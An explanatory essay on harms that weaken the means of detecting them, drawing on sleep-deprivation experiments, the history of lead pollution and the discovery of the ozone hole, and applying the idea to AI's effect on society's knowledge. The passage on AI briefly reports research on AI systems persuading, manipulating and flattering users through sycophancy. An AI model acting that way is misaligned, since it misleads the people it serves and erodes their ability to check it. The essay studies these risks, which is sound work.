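# Harms that damage society's ability to detect them: lead, ozone and AI

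## What does it mean for a harm to damage the means of detecting it?

A self-concealing harm is one that, as it grows, reduces the chance that anyone will notice or prove it. This happens when the harm also damages the instruments, people or institutions that would otherwise have reported it. Most harms become easier to detect as they grow. A leaking roof, for example, leaves a larger stain on the ceiling the longer it leaks.

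Lead pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer are two well-known cases in which scientists found a slow, invisible harm and governments then acted on the finding. Lead had also contaminated laboratories where chemists measured it, so the usual account, that neither harm affected the science that exposed it, is only partly true for lead. Some researchers have recently raised a related worry about artificial intelligence (AI). People now use AI to read, write, check facts and form judgments, which are the same activities they would need to find out how AI is affecting them.

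### Detection as a chain of five steps

A society's detection capacity is its ability to measure a change, compare it with a normal state, establish its cause and make the finding known. A harm can damage any of these steps.

1. A measurable change. The harm has to alter something that somebody could in principle measure. A harm breaks this step when it spoils the sign itself. Officials who invite public comments on a proposed rule, for example, tend to take a fluent and well-argued letter as a sign of effort and concern. As Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, point out, that sign stops meaning anything once AI ghostwriting is everywhere, even if a real and verified person sends every letter.
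2. An instrument or observer that records the change. A flood can carry away the river gauge that was recording its height.
3. A baseline or a comparison group. The baseline is the state of things before or without the harm, and a comparison group consists of people or places that the suspected cause has not reached. If a pollutant spreads to every town, no unexposed town remains, and a raised rate of illness looks like the ordinary one.
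4. An inference about cause. A poison that impairs memory can leave a patient unable to tell the doctor what he ate or handled before he fell ill. The doctor then has the symptoms without the history that would explain them.
5. Publication that others believe. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term "epistemic flood" for a state in which producing plausible content costs far less than checking and correcting it. A true warning can appear in such a flood and still fail, because readers have little means of telling it from the rest.

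Detection requires every step to succeed, so one broken step is enough to hide a harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. Detection then succeeds about 59% of the time. If the harm lowers one step's success rate to 30%, detection succeeds only about 20% of the time, even though the other four steps work as well as before.

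As a harm grows, it usually produces a larger change, which is easier to measure. But the growth may also impair the observers, weaken the comparison group or make reports less credible. The harm becomes harder to detect as it grows only if this damage outweighs the stronger signal.

Actual investigations are messier than this. A doctor may suspect a cause before anyone has measured anything, and that suspicion may prompt the measurement. A society also tends to have more than one way to detect the same harm. A coroner, an insurer and a school nurse might each come across the same poison, and if the harm stops one of them from detecting it, the others may still be able to.

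### Latent and suppressed harms

Latent and suppressed harms are easy to confuse with self-concealing ones. A latent harm is invisible so far because its effects take time to appear. The cancers caused by asbestos, for example, commonly develop decades after a worker has breathed in the fibres. A suppressed harm is one that interested parties hide or dispute while the means of detecting it still work. For example, a manufacturer might hide the results of its own safety tests, but anyone who repeated the tests would get the same results.

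The distinction matters because the remedies differ. To detect a latent harm, researchers need patience, stored samples and long follow-up of the same people. To expose a suppressed harm, a society needs disclosure laws, protection for whistleblowers and laboratories that do not depend on the manufacturer's money. These remedies do little against a harm that damages the means of detecting it. Detecting that kind of harm requires at least one independent detector, meaning an instrument, person or institution whose functioning does not depend on what it monitors.

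Suppression and self-concealment can be hard to distinguish in practice. A firm that sells a harmful product earns more as the harm spreads, and it can spend some of that money disputing the evidence. Concealment then grows with the harm, but because people choose to conceal it, and an honest laboratory could still reach the right answer. If the firm then buys the laboratories, it also damages the means of detection.

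Lead is the standard candidate for a harm that combines three problems. It does slow damage, an industry defended its use, and it contaminated laboratories. A historian who finds a company's hidden memos about such a harm has explained some of the delay in recognizing it, but may wrongly think she has explained all of it.

### A measured case in individual people

Sleep researchers have observed a mild version of a harm that conceals itself under controlled conditions. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen, then at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues published an experiment on people who slept too little for two weeks. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a summary by the scheduling software company Soon, describes the design and results in detail.

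The experiment involved 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. The researchers randomly assigned 35 of them to four, six or eight hours in bed per night for 14 nights. The other 13 took part in a separate experiment and stayed awake for 88 hours. Every two hours while awake, the participants took a battery of tests. These included a ten-minute vigilance test, in which any reaction slower than half a second counted as a lapse, and a test of working memory that involved substituting symbols for digits. The participants also rated their own sleepiness on two standard scales.

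People who had eight hours in bed showed no reliable decline. In the groups with six and four hours, lapses of attention piled up almost in a straight line from day to day. By the end, the six-hour group did as badly on vigilance and working memory as people who had gone one whole night without sleep, and the four-hour group did as badly as people who had gone two. (A common version of the finding, that six hours a night amounts to two lost nights, runs the two groups together.)

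The sleepiness ratings followed a different course, rising over 14 short nights by about one point on the Stanford scale, one of the two that the participants used. Three days without any sleep raised them by more than two points. Most of the increase in the restricted groups came early, and the ratings then flattened. The four-hour group's ratings did not rise significantly faster than the six-hour group's, although the four-hour group performed worse. Delta power, the strength of the slow brain waves that researchers use to gauge the pressure to sleep, tracked the impairment no better than the ratings did, showing no significant progressive change across the 14 nights.

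Short sleep damaged the second step of the chain, the observer, and only when the observer was the sleeper. The change could still be measured, because a timer unaffected by sleep loss recorded the lapses and the eight-hour group supplied a comparison. But the sleepers could not reliably judge how they were doing, and most people at home have no other way to detect the harm.

Van Dongen told HealthDay's *When You Don't Snooze, You Lose* that people in this condition "are not subjectively aware of their impairment". The ratings support a slightly weaker claim. Participants did report feeling sleepier, but they mostly failed to notice that things were still getting worse. They also rated how sleepy they felt, not how well they were performing, so their unawareness of the impairment is an inference, though a reasonable one. The same kind of loss was much plainer to the participants who stayed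 awake for 88 hours straight, whose ratings kept rising almost in step with the hours.

A claim that a harm hides itself is incomplete without stating from whom and how much. For example, people who sleep too little fail to notice a good part of the resulting impairment, which a reaction-time test still detects.

The experiment has limits. Each condition had only 9 to 13 people, six of the 48 participants were women, and everyone lived in a laboratory without caffeine or work. The comparison with whole nights of lost sleep uses a group that the researchers did not randomize with the others. The journal also printed a correction in 2004.

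A second experiment from the same year found a different pattern of decline. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003) gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed for a week. Reaction speed in the five- and seven-hour groups fell at first and then seemed to settle at a lower level, while in the three-hour group it kept falling. If that pattern is right for moderate restriction, the gap between how impaired people feel and how impaired they are may stop widening after some days. Their reactions would still be slower, as they were in the five- and seven-hour groups even after three nights of recovery sleep.

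The case also suggests how to treat claims that a harm conceals itself. Such claims are easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a lack of evidence by supposing that the harm has hidden it, and then nothing could count against the theory. Anyone making a serious claim has to name the step that the harm damages and find a check that the harm can't affect, as sleep loss couldn't affect the timer. If that check finds nothing, the claim is weaker. We can describe only the self-concealing harms that somebody eventually detected, so the known cases are probably the milder ones, and no method fully removes this difficulty.

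### The worry about AI

Epistemic erosion is the gradual loss of a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and correct mistaken ones ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The term was in use by June 2024, when Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, interviewed John Wihbey, an associate professor at Northeastern University who had just published a paper on the subject.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) has since made the case at greater length. Its thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The paper defines epistemic risks as threats to people's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason soundly and maintain their sources of information, and it traces these risks to three mechanisms.

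The first mechanism is persuasion and manipulation, which includes both deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation or incitement to crime, and unintended effects such as sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users. Another is cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Yang and colleagues argue that AI allows a fundamentally different kind of offloading from earlier technologies. The last is feedback loops, in which people pick up ideas from AI systems, AI systems pick up ideas from people and from each other, and the range of ideas available to both narrows.

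Each mechanism affects a different stage of detection. Offloading may weaken the observer, if people who stop checking things lose the skill; experiments on AI users test this directly. Persuasion mainly affects whether others believe a true report. Feedback loops have a less obvious effect. Detection often starts with one person who sees something her colleagues have missed. If they all consult the same few systems, they are more likely to miss the same things, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it used to be.

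Yang and colleagues describe a risk and give evidence for its parts, but they do not forecast that it will happen. They write that AI *can* persuade and manipulate, and that offloading *risks* cognitive decline. They assert that feedback loops already make ideas more uniform, and add that these loops may also lead to fragmentation. They judge it likely that the mechanisms amplify one another. They are most cautious about the outcome that matters most here, the loss of the capacity to deal with risks, writing that it "may be critical to act before that capacity is eroded". Their abstract gives no date or probability for the erosion. It also includes the opposite possibility, that AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how people reason, though they add that this will not happen by default.

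Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* goes further, describing a change already under way in which AI produces claims faster than peer review and expert checking can handle them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions and argue that all seven are already visible to varying degrees. They also come closest to describing a harm that conceals itself. They argue that if AI wears down public consensus and regulatory enforcement, it wears down the institutions society relies on to govern AI. Bengio is an author of both their draft and the paper by Yang and colleagues, so the two are not wholly separate opinions.

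The harms that concern Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues can arise from AI systems that behave well in each exchange. One helpful, accurate, polite submission to a government agency does no damage, but a million of them can be more than the agency can read. An inspector who examined each submission separately would find nothing wrong, so detecting the harm requires measuring how well the agency is working. They concede that institutions were imperfect and unequal before AI arrived, which makes the measurement harder, since an agency that is failing now may have been failing already.

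Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, which develop AI, have described a similar danger. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which AI systems carry out research, reporting and teaching with little human direction. They warn that people's critical review of AI systems could become obsolete, depending on how much autonomy people grant the systems. They also expect that well-calibrated systems could strengthen human judgment.

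Some AI deceptions do not damage the means of detecting them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that in January 2024, automated calls with an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the coming primary. The callers also faked the number the calls seemed to come from. This was a suppressed harm, because people hid it on purpose but the means of exposing it still worked. It would start to become a self-concealing harm if such calls became so common that the people who trace and refute them could no longer keep up.

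A society can also lose the capacity to respond to a harm while keeping the capacity to detect it. People might see clearly what AI was doing to schools or newspapers and still be too divided to act. Yang and colleagues warn of both failures, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A government that waits before acting on an ordinary harm usually gets better evidence. If the harm damages the means of detecting it, the evidence may get worse, so the usual reason for waiting disappears. But the same reasoning would justify action against any imagined danger that nobody could find. The argument for acting early on AI carries weight only to the extent that researchers can show, by some means that AI has not affected, that a particular step in detecting harm is getting weaker as the use of AI grows.

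## Did lead pollution and ozone loss damage the means by which they were found?

Lead pollution damaged the means by which it was found, but ozone loss did not. Lead contaminated laboratories. It also got into the people researchers assumed were unexposed, so for about forty years scientists mistook polluted levels for natural ones. The instruments that measured ozone kept working as the ozone above them thinned, although scientists nearly missed the loss for other reasons.

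### Leaded gasoline and its chief investigator

In 1921 General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, stopped car engines from knocking, and gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. Workers in the plants that made the compound began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. (Herbert Needleman was a physician who had spent decades campaigning on lead himself, and he makes no secret of which of the two men in his title he admired.)

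The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925 to consider whether leaded gasoline put the public at risk. Robert Kehoe, a young medical researcher at the University of Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, told the conference that the makers would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual danger. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that this rule shaped American policy on lead for nearly four decades. The public health experts expected harm but had few data, since most of the data at the conference came from the industry or from studies it had sponsored.

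A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might in time cause chronic disease. The committee wanted the investigation to continue, but the Public Health Service declined to pay for it and, on Kehoe's advice, left the work to the industry.

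The industry built Kehoe a laboratory, paid all but one dollar a year of his salary, which came from the university, and financed most of his research. According to Needleman, industry supplied virtually all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, most of it to Kehoe. Kehoe wrote to the president of his university that his laboratory was then the only source of new information on safe levels of lead. A company that demands proof of harm is unlikely to get it if the company also funds nearly all the research.

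So far this is suppression, or something close to it. But even an independent laboratory using the ordinary methods of the time would probably have measured lead incorrectly.

### Two comparison groups, both exposed

Kehoe first measured lead in men who handled tetraethyl lead at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio, and, for comparison, in men at the same plant who did not. He found lead in the blood of the comparison group too, and concluded that lead was a "normal" constituent of the human body. Critics objected that the comparison group still worked in a plant that made the compound.

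Kehoe then went to a rural village outside Mexico City. He tested the soil, food, water and tableware for lead, along with the residents' blood, urine and feces. The residents had lead in them as well, and he reported this as proof. But they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe had found lead in the dishes himself and dismissed the finding.

The trip was a sensible idea, badly followed through. A farming village far from any tetraethyl lead plant might have shown what people are like without leaded gasoline. But people had used lead in glazes, pipes and paint for centuries, and a true comparison group would have had to be free of all of them. The Dayton workers and the Mexican villagers had taken in lead by separate routes, and because the results were alike, one group seemed to confirm the other. (Researchers who now look for survey answers or texts that AI has not touched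 face a related problem.)

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), objected to calling lead levels "normal" because most people took the word to mean both "near the average" and "natural", and therefore harmless. He proposed calling the average level "typical" and keeping "natural" for the level in bodies and surroundings before people contaminated them.

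The meaning of a lead measurement depended on what it was compared with. Kehoe had concluded from experiments in exposure chambers that about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air was safe. City air in the 1960s held a little over 1 microgram, nearly a hundred times less than his limit. Patterson estimated that preindustrial air had held 0.0005 micrograms, so by his estimate the same city air contained some 2,000 times the natural amount.

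### What lead in the laboratory did to the readings

Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers would have needed a clean laboratory to measure natural lead levels. Needleman writes that Kehoe and others in the field missed the difference between typical and natural levels because their reagents (the chemicals used in an analysis), instruments and laboratory air all contained lead.

The standard way to correct for such contamination is to run a blank, a sample that should contain none of the substance, through the whole procedure and subtract whatever is measured in it. This works when the blank contains much less of the substance than the sample does. When the stray lead far exceeds the lead in the sample, chemists are subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, and the difference is too uncertain to show the true value.

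Stray lead adds roughly the same amount to every sample, so contamination that hardly changes a high reading can swamp a low one. In *"Ultra-Clean" Isotope Dilution/Mass Spectrometric Analyses for Lead in Human Blood Plasma*, Everson and Patterson (1980) used an ultra-clean laboratory to measure lead in the blood of two people, one with typical exposure and one with high exposure. Whole blood contained 110 micrograms per litre in the first person and 800 in the second. Plasma, the liquid part of blood without the cells, contained 0.02 and 2 micrograms per litre. They concluded that other laboratories had greatly overestimated lead in plasma.

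The table below compares their results with those of an imaginary laboratory that adds 2 micrograms per litre of stray lead to every sample, a figure assumed for illustration.

| Sample | Typical exposure (µg/L) | High exposure (µg/L) | High divided by typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma, clean laboratory | 0.02 | 2 | 100 |
| Plasma, 2 µg/L of stray lead | 2.02 | 4 | about 2 |
| Whole blood, clean laboratory | 110 | 800 | about 7.3 |
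| Whole blood, 2 µg/L of stray lead | 112 | 802 | about 7.2 |

Contamination in an ordinary laboratory could make a hundredfold difference in plasma lead look twofold, but it barely changed measurements of whole blood. Such a laboratory could therefore still recognize a badly poisoned worker from his blood, but it could not reliably measure concentrations as low as the natural level. If Patterson was right that typical blood held about 100 times the natural amount of lead, an unexposed person's blood would have contained only a few micrograms per litre, and contamination might have doubled that without anyone noticing. Everson and Patterson tested only two people and called their data preliminary, so the size of the earlier error is uncertain.

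Manufacturers sealed food cans with lead solder. *Lead in Albacore* (Settle and Patterson, 1980) reported that canned tuna contained 10,000 times the natural concentration of lead, and that errors in analysis had kept this from being discovered for decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *High lead levels in food cans may be a hazard*, published the same year, adds that Settle and Patterson repeated government laboratories' measurements and found them wrong by factors as large as 1,000.

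Suppose canning increases the lead in fish 10,000-fold. If stray lead in a laboratory raises the measurement for fresh fish 1,000-fold but barely affects the one for canned fish, the laboratory will conclude that canning increases lead only tenfold. Regulators did believe that soldered cans raised lead only a few times above the natural background, well within safe limits.

Those errors are the best evidence that industry money does not explain everything. A government chemist measuring lead in tuna had no obvious reason to make the natural level look high, but still did so. The factor of 1,000 is Settle and Patterson's own finding, but contamination adds lead to a sample, so it makes readings too high.

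Lead contamination also affected experiments on lead's effects. Settle and Patterson wrote that biologists had unknowingly used reagents, nutrients and controls containing far more lead than occurs in nature. If the control cells already contain lead, comparing them with cells given more shows only the effect of the added lead, and nobody has observed a cell without any. Repeating work in another laboratory usually guards against one laboratory's mistake, but here every laboratory was likely to make the same one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both a system and the safeguard meant to catch its failure.

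### Patterson's way out

Patterson came to Caltech in 1952 to work out the age of the Earth, not to study pollution. Uranium decays into lead at known rates, so the proportions of the two metals in a rock or meteorite give its age, provided no stray lead has got in. He built his own clean room, and in 1956 he published an age of 4.55 billion years. *Getting the lead out* (Smith, 2015) reproduces a 1957 photograph of Patterson redistilling a reagent because he did not trust the purity of commercial chemicals.

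The work gave Patterson an independent reason, which the toxicologists lacked, to expect very little lead. His reagents, and the soil and ice he analysed, held much more than theory predicted. He decided that the excess reflected conditions outside the laboratory, so the contamination that had misled other researchers became his first evidence of pollution.

Patterson's laboratory had filtered air, staff in gowns and masks, and reagents and water purified of lead. These precautions made his measurements reliable, but he still needed a baseline, so he had to find material too old or too remote for industrial lead to have reached it.

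In 1965, when he published the paper that made him notorious among toxicologists, he did not yet have such material for the human body. He inferred the natural level from the proportions of lead and related metals, such as barium and calcium, in people and their surroundings. Caltech's *Lead*, a magazine article from that October, reports his main result that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount. It also says that direct measurements might come later from sources such as frozen mammoth tissue or old teeth. His critics were wrong about the conclusion, but the number they attacked was still an inference, made by a man trained to study rocks.

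His evidence about where the lead came from was firmer. According to Caltech's fiftieth-anniversary account of the paper, he and a colleague found plenty of lead at the surface of the sea off southern California and rapidly less with depth, the pattern to expect if lead was falling from the air. They then collected snow at 7,000 feet on Mount Lassen, about 500 miles north of Los Angeles, and found contamination 10 to 100 times worse than at sea.

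Lead has four common isotopes, atoms with different numbers of neutrons, and their proportions vary by source. The proportions in the mountain snow matched those in Los Angeles air and San Diego gasoline, but not those in prehistoric sediment from the sea floor. If stray lead from the laboratory had dominated all the samples, the sediment would have matched too. This check is only partial, because snow contains far less lead than sediment and so is much easier to contaminate.

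Patterson's group then turned to old and remote samples. They took cores from the Greenland ice, where each layer holds the lead that fell when it formed, and sliced them to date the rise of lead in the atmosphere. The first samples showed a substantial increase over recent decades. Patterson also measured lead in ancient human remains and in tuna from deep water, which his team took great care to keep clean while bringing it to the surface. *Lead concentrations in the northeast Pacific* (Schaule and Patterson, 1981) describes the sampler the group used for seawater, which was protected against lead from the research ship.

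Settle and Patterson compiled the results in 1980. The American diet contained about 0.2 parts per million of lead, compared with an estimated 0.002 or less in prehistoric diets. The skeletons of typical Americans held about 500 times as much lead as those of Peruvians who had lived in an unpolluted environment 1,800 years earlier. Estimates of the multiple still vary. Patterson put it at 100 in 1965, and a more recent review, *Animal Models of Childhood Exposure to Lead or Manganese*, gives a range from more than 50 to 500.

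Typical lead levels were far above natural ones, but this did not by itself prove that they were harmful. Kehoe argued that the human body had adapted to lead. Patterson answered that a few thousand years of exposure was far too short for that, and that lead poisoning was a continuum, with the classical disease only at its extreme end. Neither man had much direct evidence about low doses in 1965.

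Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publication so that readers could see its faults. Patterson wrote to Needleman in 1992 that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, then tried to buy him with research money. Afterwards Patterson lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him dismissed. This may have been retaliation, but the account rests on his memory of events nearly thirty years earlier.

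In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson both testified before a Senate subcommittee under Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen since 1937, despite the increase in traffic. Needleman points out that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites and the later ones did not, which may explain the apparent decline. A week after Kehoe, Patterson testified that data from the National Air Sampling Network, which Kehoe did not run, showed lead rising in Cincinnati.

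The National Academy of Sciences left Patterson off a committee on airborne lead, while scientists from Ethyl, DuPont and Kehoe's laboratory served as its consultants. In 1972 the committee reported no conclusive evidence that lead in air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to lead in the blood. American refiners nevertheless cut back on leaded gasoline from the 1970s, and the average level in children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the time Needleman wrote. Researchers could now compare the same country with a great deal of leaded gasoline and with very little, which Kehoe had never been able to do.

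### Did lead make people less able to notice it?

Lead damages the developing brain, so it might also have impaired the people whose job was to detect it. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimate that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970.

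The nine digits come from multiplication and don't indicate precision. The national blood surveys began in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated earlier blood lead levels from how much leaded gasoline Americans had burned. They converted blood lead into IQ using a pooled analysis of seven long-term studies of children.

Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the pooled analysis did not adequately control for social and family factors, and that its investigators had chosen the measure of exposure with the strongest link to IQ. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had decided in advance to choose the measure this way, to limit the number of comparisons, and that Ernhart was originally one of the investigators who agreed to this. Deciding in advance answers the charge of searching for a result, but it does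 not rule out confounding.

A loss of this size could make harms harder to detect. If every member of a population lost 5.9 IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the share scoring above 130 would fall from about 2.3% to about 0.8%. Fewer people would then be likely to make discoveries like Patterson's.

However, there is no evidence that this loss delayed the detection of lead pollution, and the dates make it unlikely. Patterson was born in 1922, the year before leaded gasoline went on sale. The most heavily exposed Americans were born between 1951 and 1980, so the oldest of them were about 14 when his paper appeared. By the time those born in the late 1960s were old enough to run laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency had banned lead in gasoline. Older generations had also been exposed to lead, through paint and pipes, but nobody has traced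 a missed or late finding to that exposure.

Universal exposure did make the effect on IQ harder to study. McFarland and colleagues estimate that essentially every American child born from 1966 to 1975 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Researchers could compare children who had more lead with children who had less, but, like Kehoe, they had no unexposed group. Each microgram also does more damage at low levels than at high ones, so comparing a child at 15 micrograms with a child at 25 would miss the range where IQ falls fastest.

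Doctors had long believed that lead poisoning was a short-term, easily treated illness. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that relatively low exposure reduces IQ came in 1979. PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* credits Needleman with showing that lead could do lasting harm to children who had no obvious symptoms.

Patterson's distinction between typical and natural still matters to how agencies report lead. According to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set its reference value in 2021 at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre. This value measures what is typical, since 97.5% of young American children fall below it. The agency states that the value is not based on health and that a child below it may still have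 been harmed.

### The ozone record at Halley

The ozone layer is a thin band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure its thickness in Dobson units, 100 of which would make a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at the ground. In the 1970s some scientists began to worry that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer.

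Scientists were looking for ozone loss in the wrong place. They expected from theory that it would appear first at a height of about 40 kilometres, and that total ozone around the world would fall by only about 1% a decade, too little to distinguish from natural variation for ten years or more. Nobody had predicted a large seasonal loss over Antarctica.

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956 with a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument compares sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths that it absorbs weakly. A thinner ozone layer lets more of the strongly absorbed light through. Unlike lead pollution, ozone loss therefore changes the reading without harming the instrument.

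The readings almost went unused. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British public research funder UKRI, describes how Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977 and inherited a large backlog of observations on paper sheets. When the Survey planned an open day, he decided to reassure the public that Concorde and spray cans were doing no damage by showing that current ozone values matched those of earlier years, but they did not. He worked through the backlog and found that spring ozone had been declining since the late 1970s. By 1984 the layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

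Ozone readings can also fall because an instrument is failing, and the Survey had some protection against that. In an interview in *Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999), Shanklin describes taking a new instrument to Halley in the southern summer of 1981–82 and running it beside the old one for two weeks. The two agreed once he had corrected an error in how the new one's makers had allowed for the cold, so a decline in both was probably a decline in the ozone. The Survey also calibrated its instruments on the spot from observations of the sky, without relying on the world standard instrument.

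Shanklin also had to clean the data by hand. The observers sometimes wrote down the station's local time instead of universal time, and typists confused ones with sevens. Ozone loss caused none of these errors, and he could identify most of them because they did not fit the readings around them.

### What happened to the satellite data

American satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1970. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) shows that a common story about these measurements is only partly right. In that story, NASA's computers threw away the low values as errors, so NASA learned of the hole only when the British published. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the post, admits he often told a version of the story himself. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the fullest correction. Bhartia and McPeters both worked on the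 satellite data at NASA, so they are well informed but also have an interest in how the story is told.

A satellite instrument of this kind records ultraviolet light that the atmosphere scatters back into space. Many different vertical distributions of ozone could produce nearly the same light, so the calculation needs a starting guess about how ozone varies with height. NASA's algorithm used 21 standard profiles as its guesses, built mainly from earlier measurements, with total ozone from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range and flagged them. Gavin Schmidt puts the lower cut-off at 180 units.

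Ozone loss therefore impaired one detector, to a limited extent. The algorithm relied on past measurements to define the range of plausible ozone levels, so it could not give reliable figures once ozone fell below any level previously seen. But as the hole deepened, more of the Antarctic data carried a warning flag, and a sudden jump in flagged data is itself a sign that something has changed.

The first chance to connect the two sets of measurements came in 1983. On October 10 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre to report ozone values of around 200 Dobson units at Halley and ask whether satellite data could confirm them. He wondered whether a volcanic eruption in Mexico the year before was responsible. In November he received a reply saying that a colleague had the letter, but there is no record that anyone passed the question to the Goddard Space Flight Center, where the satellite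 team worked.

Shanklin remembers it a little differently. In a comment under Schmidt's post, he wrote that those letters went to a group that flew balloons, and that he had also asked NASA's satellite ozone centre directly and received no answer. Either way, the satellite team had nothing to tell him yet. Its processing ran about nine months behind, and by Bhartia and McPeters' account it did not process the data for October 1983 until June 1984. (Schmidt gives August.)

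When the team did process the data, it noticed the flagged readings within hours, according to Bhartia and McPeters, and at first suspected a satellite malfunction. This was reasonable because the satellite, launched in 1978, was long past its one-year design life, and deposits on the optical surfaces had already degraded its ozone instruments once. After ruling that out, the team looked for a measurement from the ground.

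The obvious independent check on NASA's satellite data came from the American station at the South Pole, whose readings were public and had a good reputation. For October 1983 the station had reported about 300 Dobson units, a normal value and roughly twice what the satellite showed. This figure was wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, as the South Pole group reported in 1986 when it withdrew the figures. For some months in 1984, the NASA team's correct data therefore appeared to be false.

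Halley's readings could have settled the question, but the Survey had not sent them to the world data centre in Canada, so they were missing from the volumes that the NASA team consulted. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent new data directly to the team, which confirmed the satellite readings. In December the team submitted a conference abstract on the low ozone values. Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the Halley results in *Nature* in May 1985, and in August Bhartia showed a satellite map of the hole in Prague.

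Farman later gave the British Library's oral history project a harsher account. He said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of its October data while nobody looked at them, and he thought it mad to spend millions on an instrument and not pay one person to examine the results. But he acknowledged that "at least they didn't delete it". The abstract dated December 1984, which Schmidt obtained, supports NASA's account on the main point, since it shows that the team had found the low values five months before the British paper appeared. Farman's complaint still applies to the months before June 1984, when the readings had not been processed.

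The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also come close. At a 1984 conference in Greece, he reported that ozone over Japan's Syowa station had been unusually low in 1982, but few people paid attention. Martin Heimann wrote in another comment under Schmidt's post that those present advised Chubachi to check his instrument's calibration.

The British paper seems more likely to have sped up the science by months than by years, and its effect on the politics is unknown. The NASA abstract already existed, and Schmidt argues that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the hole soon enough. UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, would have arrived five to ten years later without the discovery when it came. That seems too long, also because, as Bhartia and McPeters note, plans to phase out the gases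 predated the discovery.

### Checks that did not share the fault

In both cases scientists became sure of the harm when a second, independent line of evidence agreed with the first. Halley measured ozone from the ground and the satellite measured it from space, with different instruments and staff, and by late 1984 both showed the loss. The evidence on lead included an estimate of how much lead a human body should contain, a match between isotopes in snow and gasoline, and ancient bones, each independent of the others.

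Kehoe told the journal that his laboratory had worked on lead carefully, step by step, for more than thirty years, and that may well have been true. But another thirty years of measuring exposed people with contaminated reagents would have made him more confident without correcting his error.

The South Pole episode shows that an independent check can also be wrong. When two detectors disagree, at least one has failed, but it takes a third detector, or a repeat measurement by the suspect one, to tell which. The NASA team got its repeat measurement after about four months. The third detector, at Halley, had been recording the loss all along, but its readings for October 1983 were in Cambridge, outside the archive NASA was searching.

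## Have other harms silenced the people or instruments that would have reported them?

China's famine of 1959 to 1961 and the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant both went partly undetected while they were happening, but the harm itself was only part of the reason. In China, the political campaign that brought on the famine had already punished the officials who might have reported it. At Fukushima, a flood cut the power to both the reactors' cooling and the instruments that would have shown the cooling had failed. The harm itself then interfered with detection when the overheating reactor made one of its own gauges unreliable.

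### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly and merge its farms into huge collectives called people's communes. The state was already the only legal buyer of grain. It set each region's procurement, the amount of grain the region had to hand over. The state used this grain to feed the cities, build reserves and pay for imported machinery, while peasants lived on what was left.

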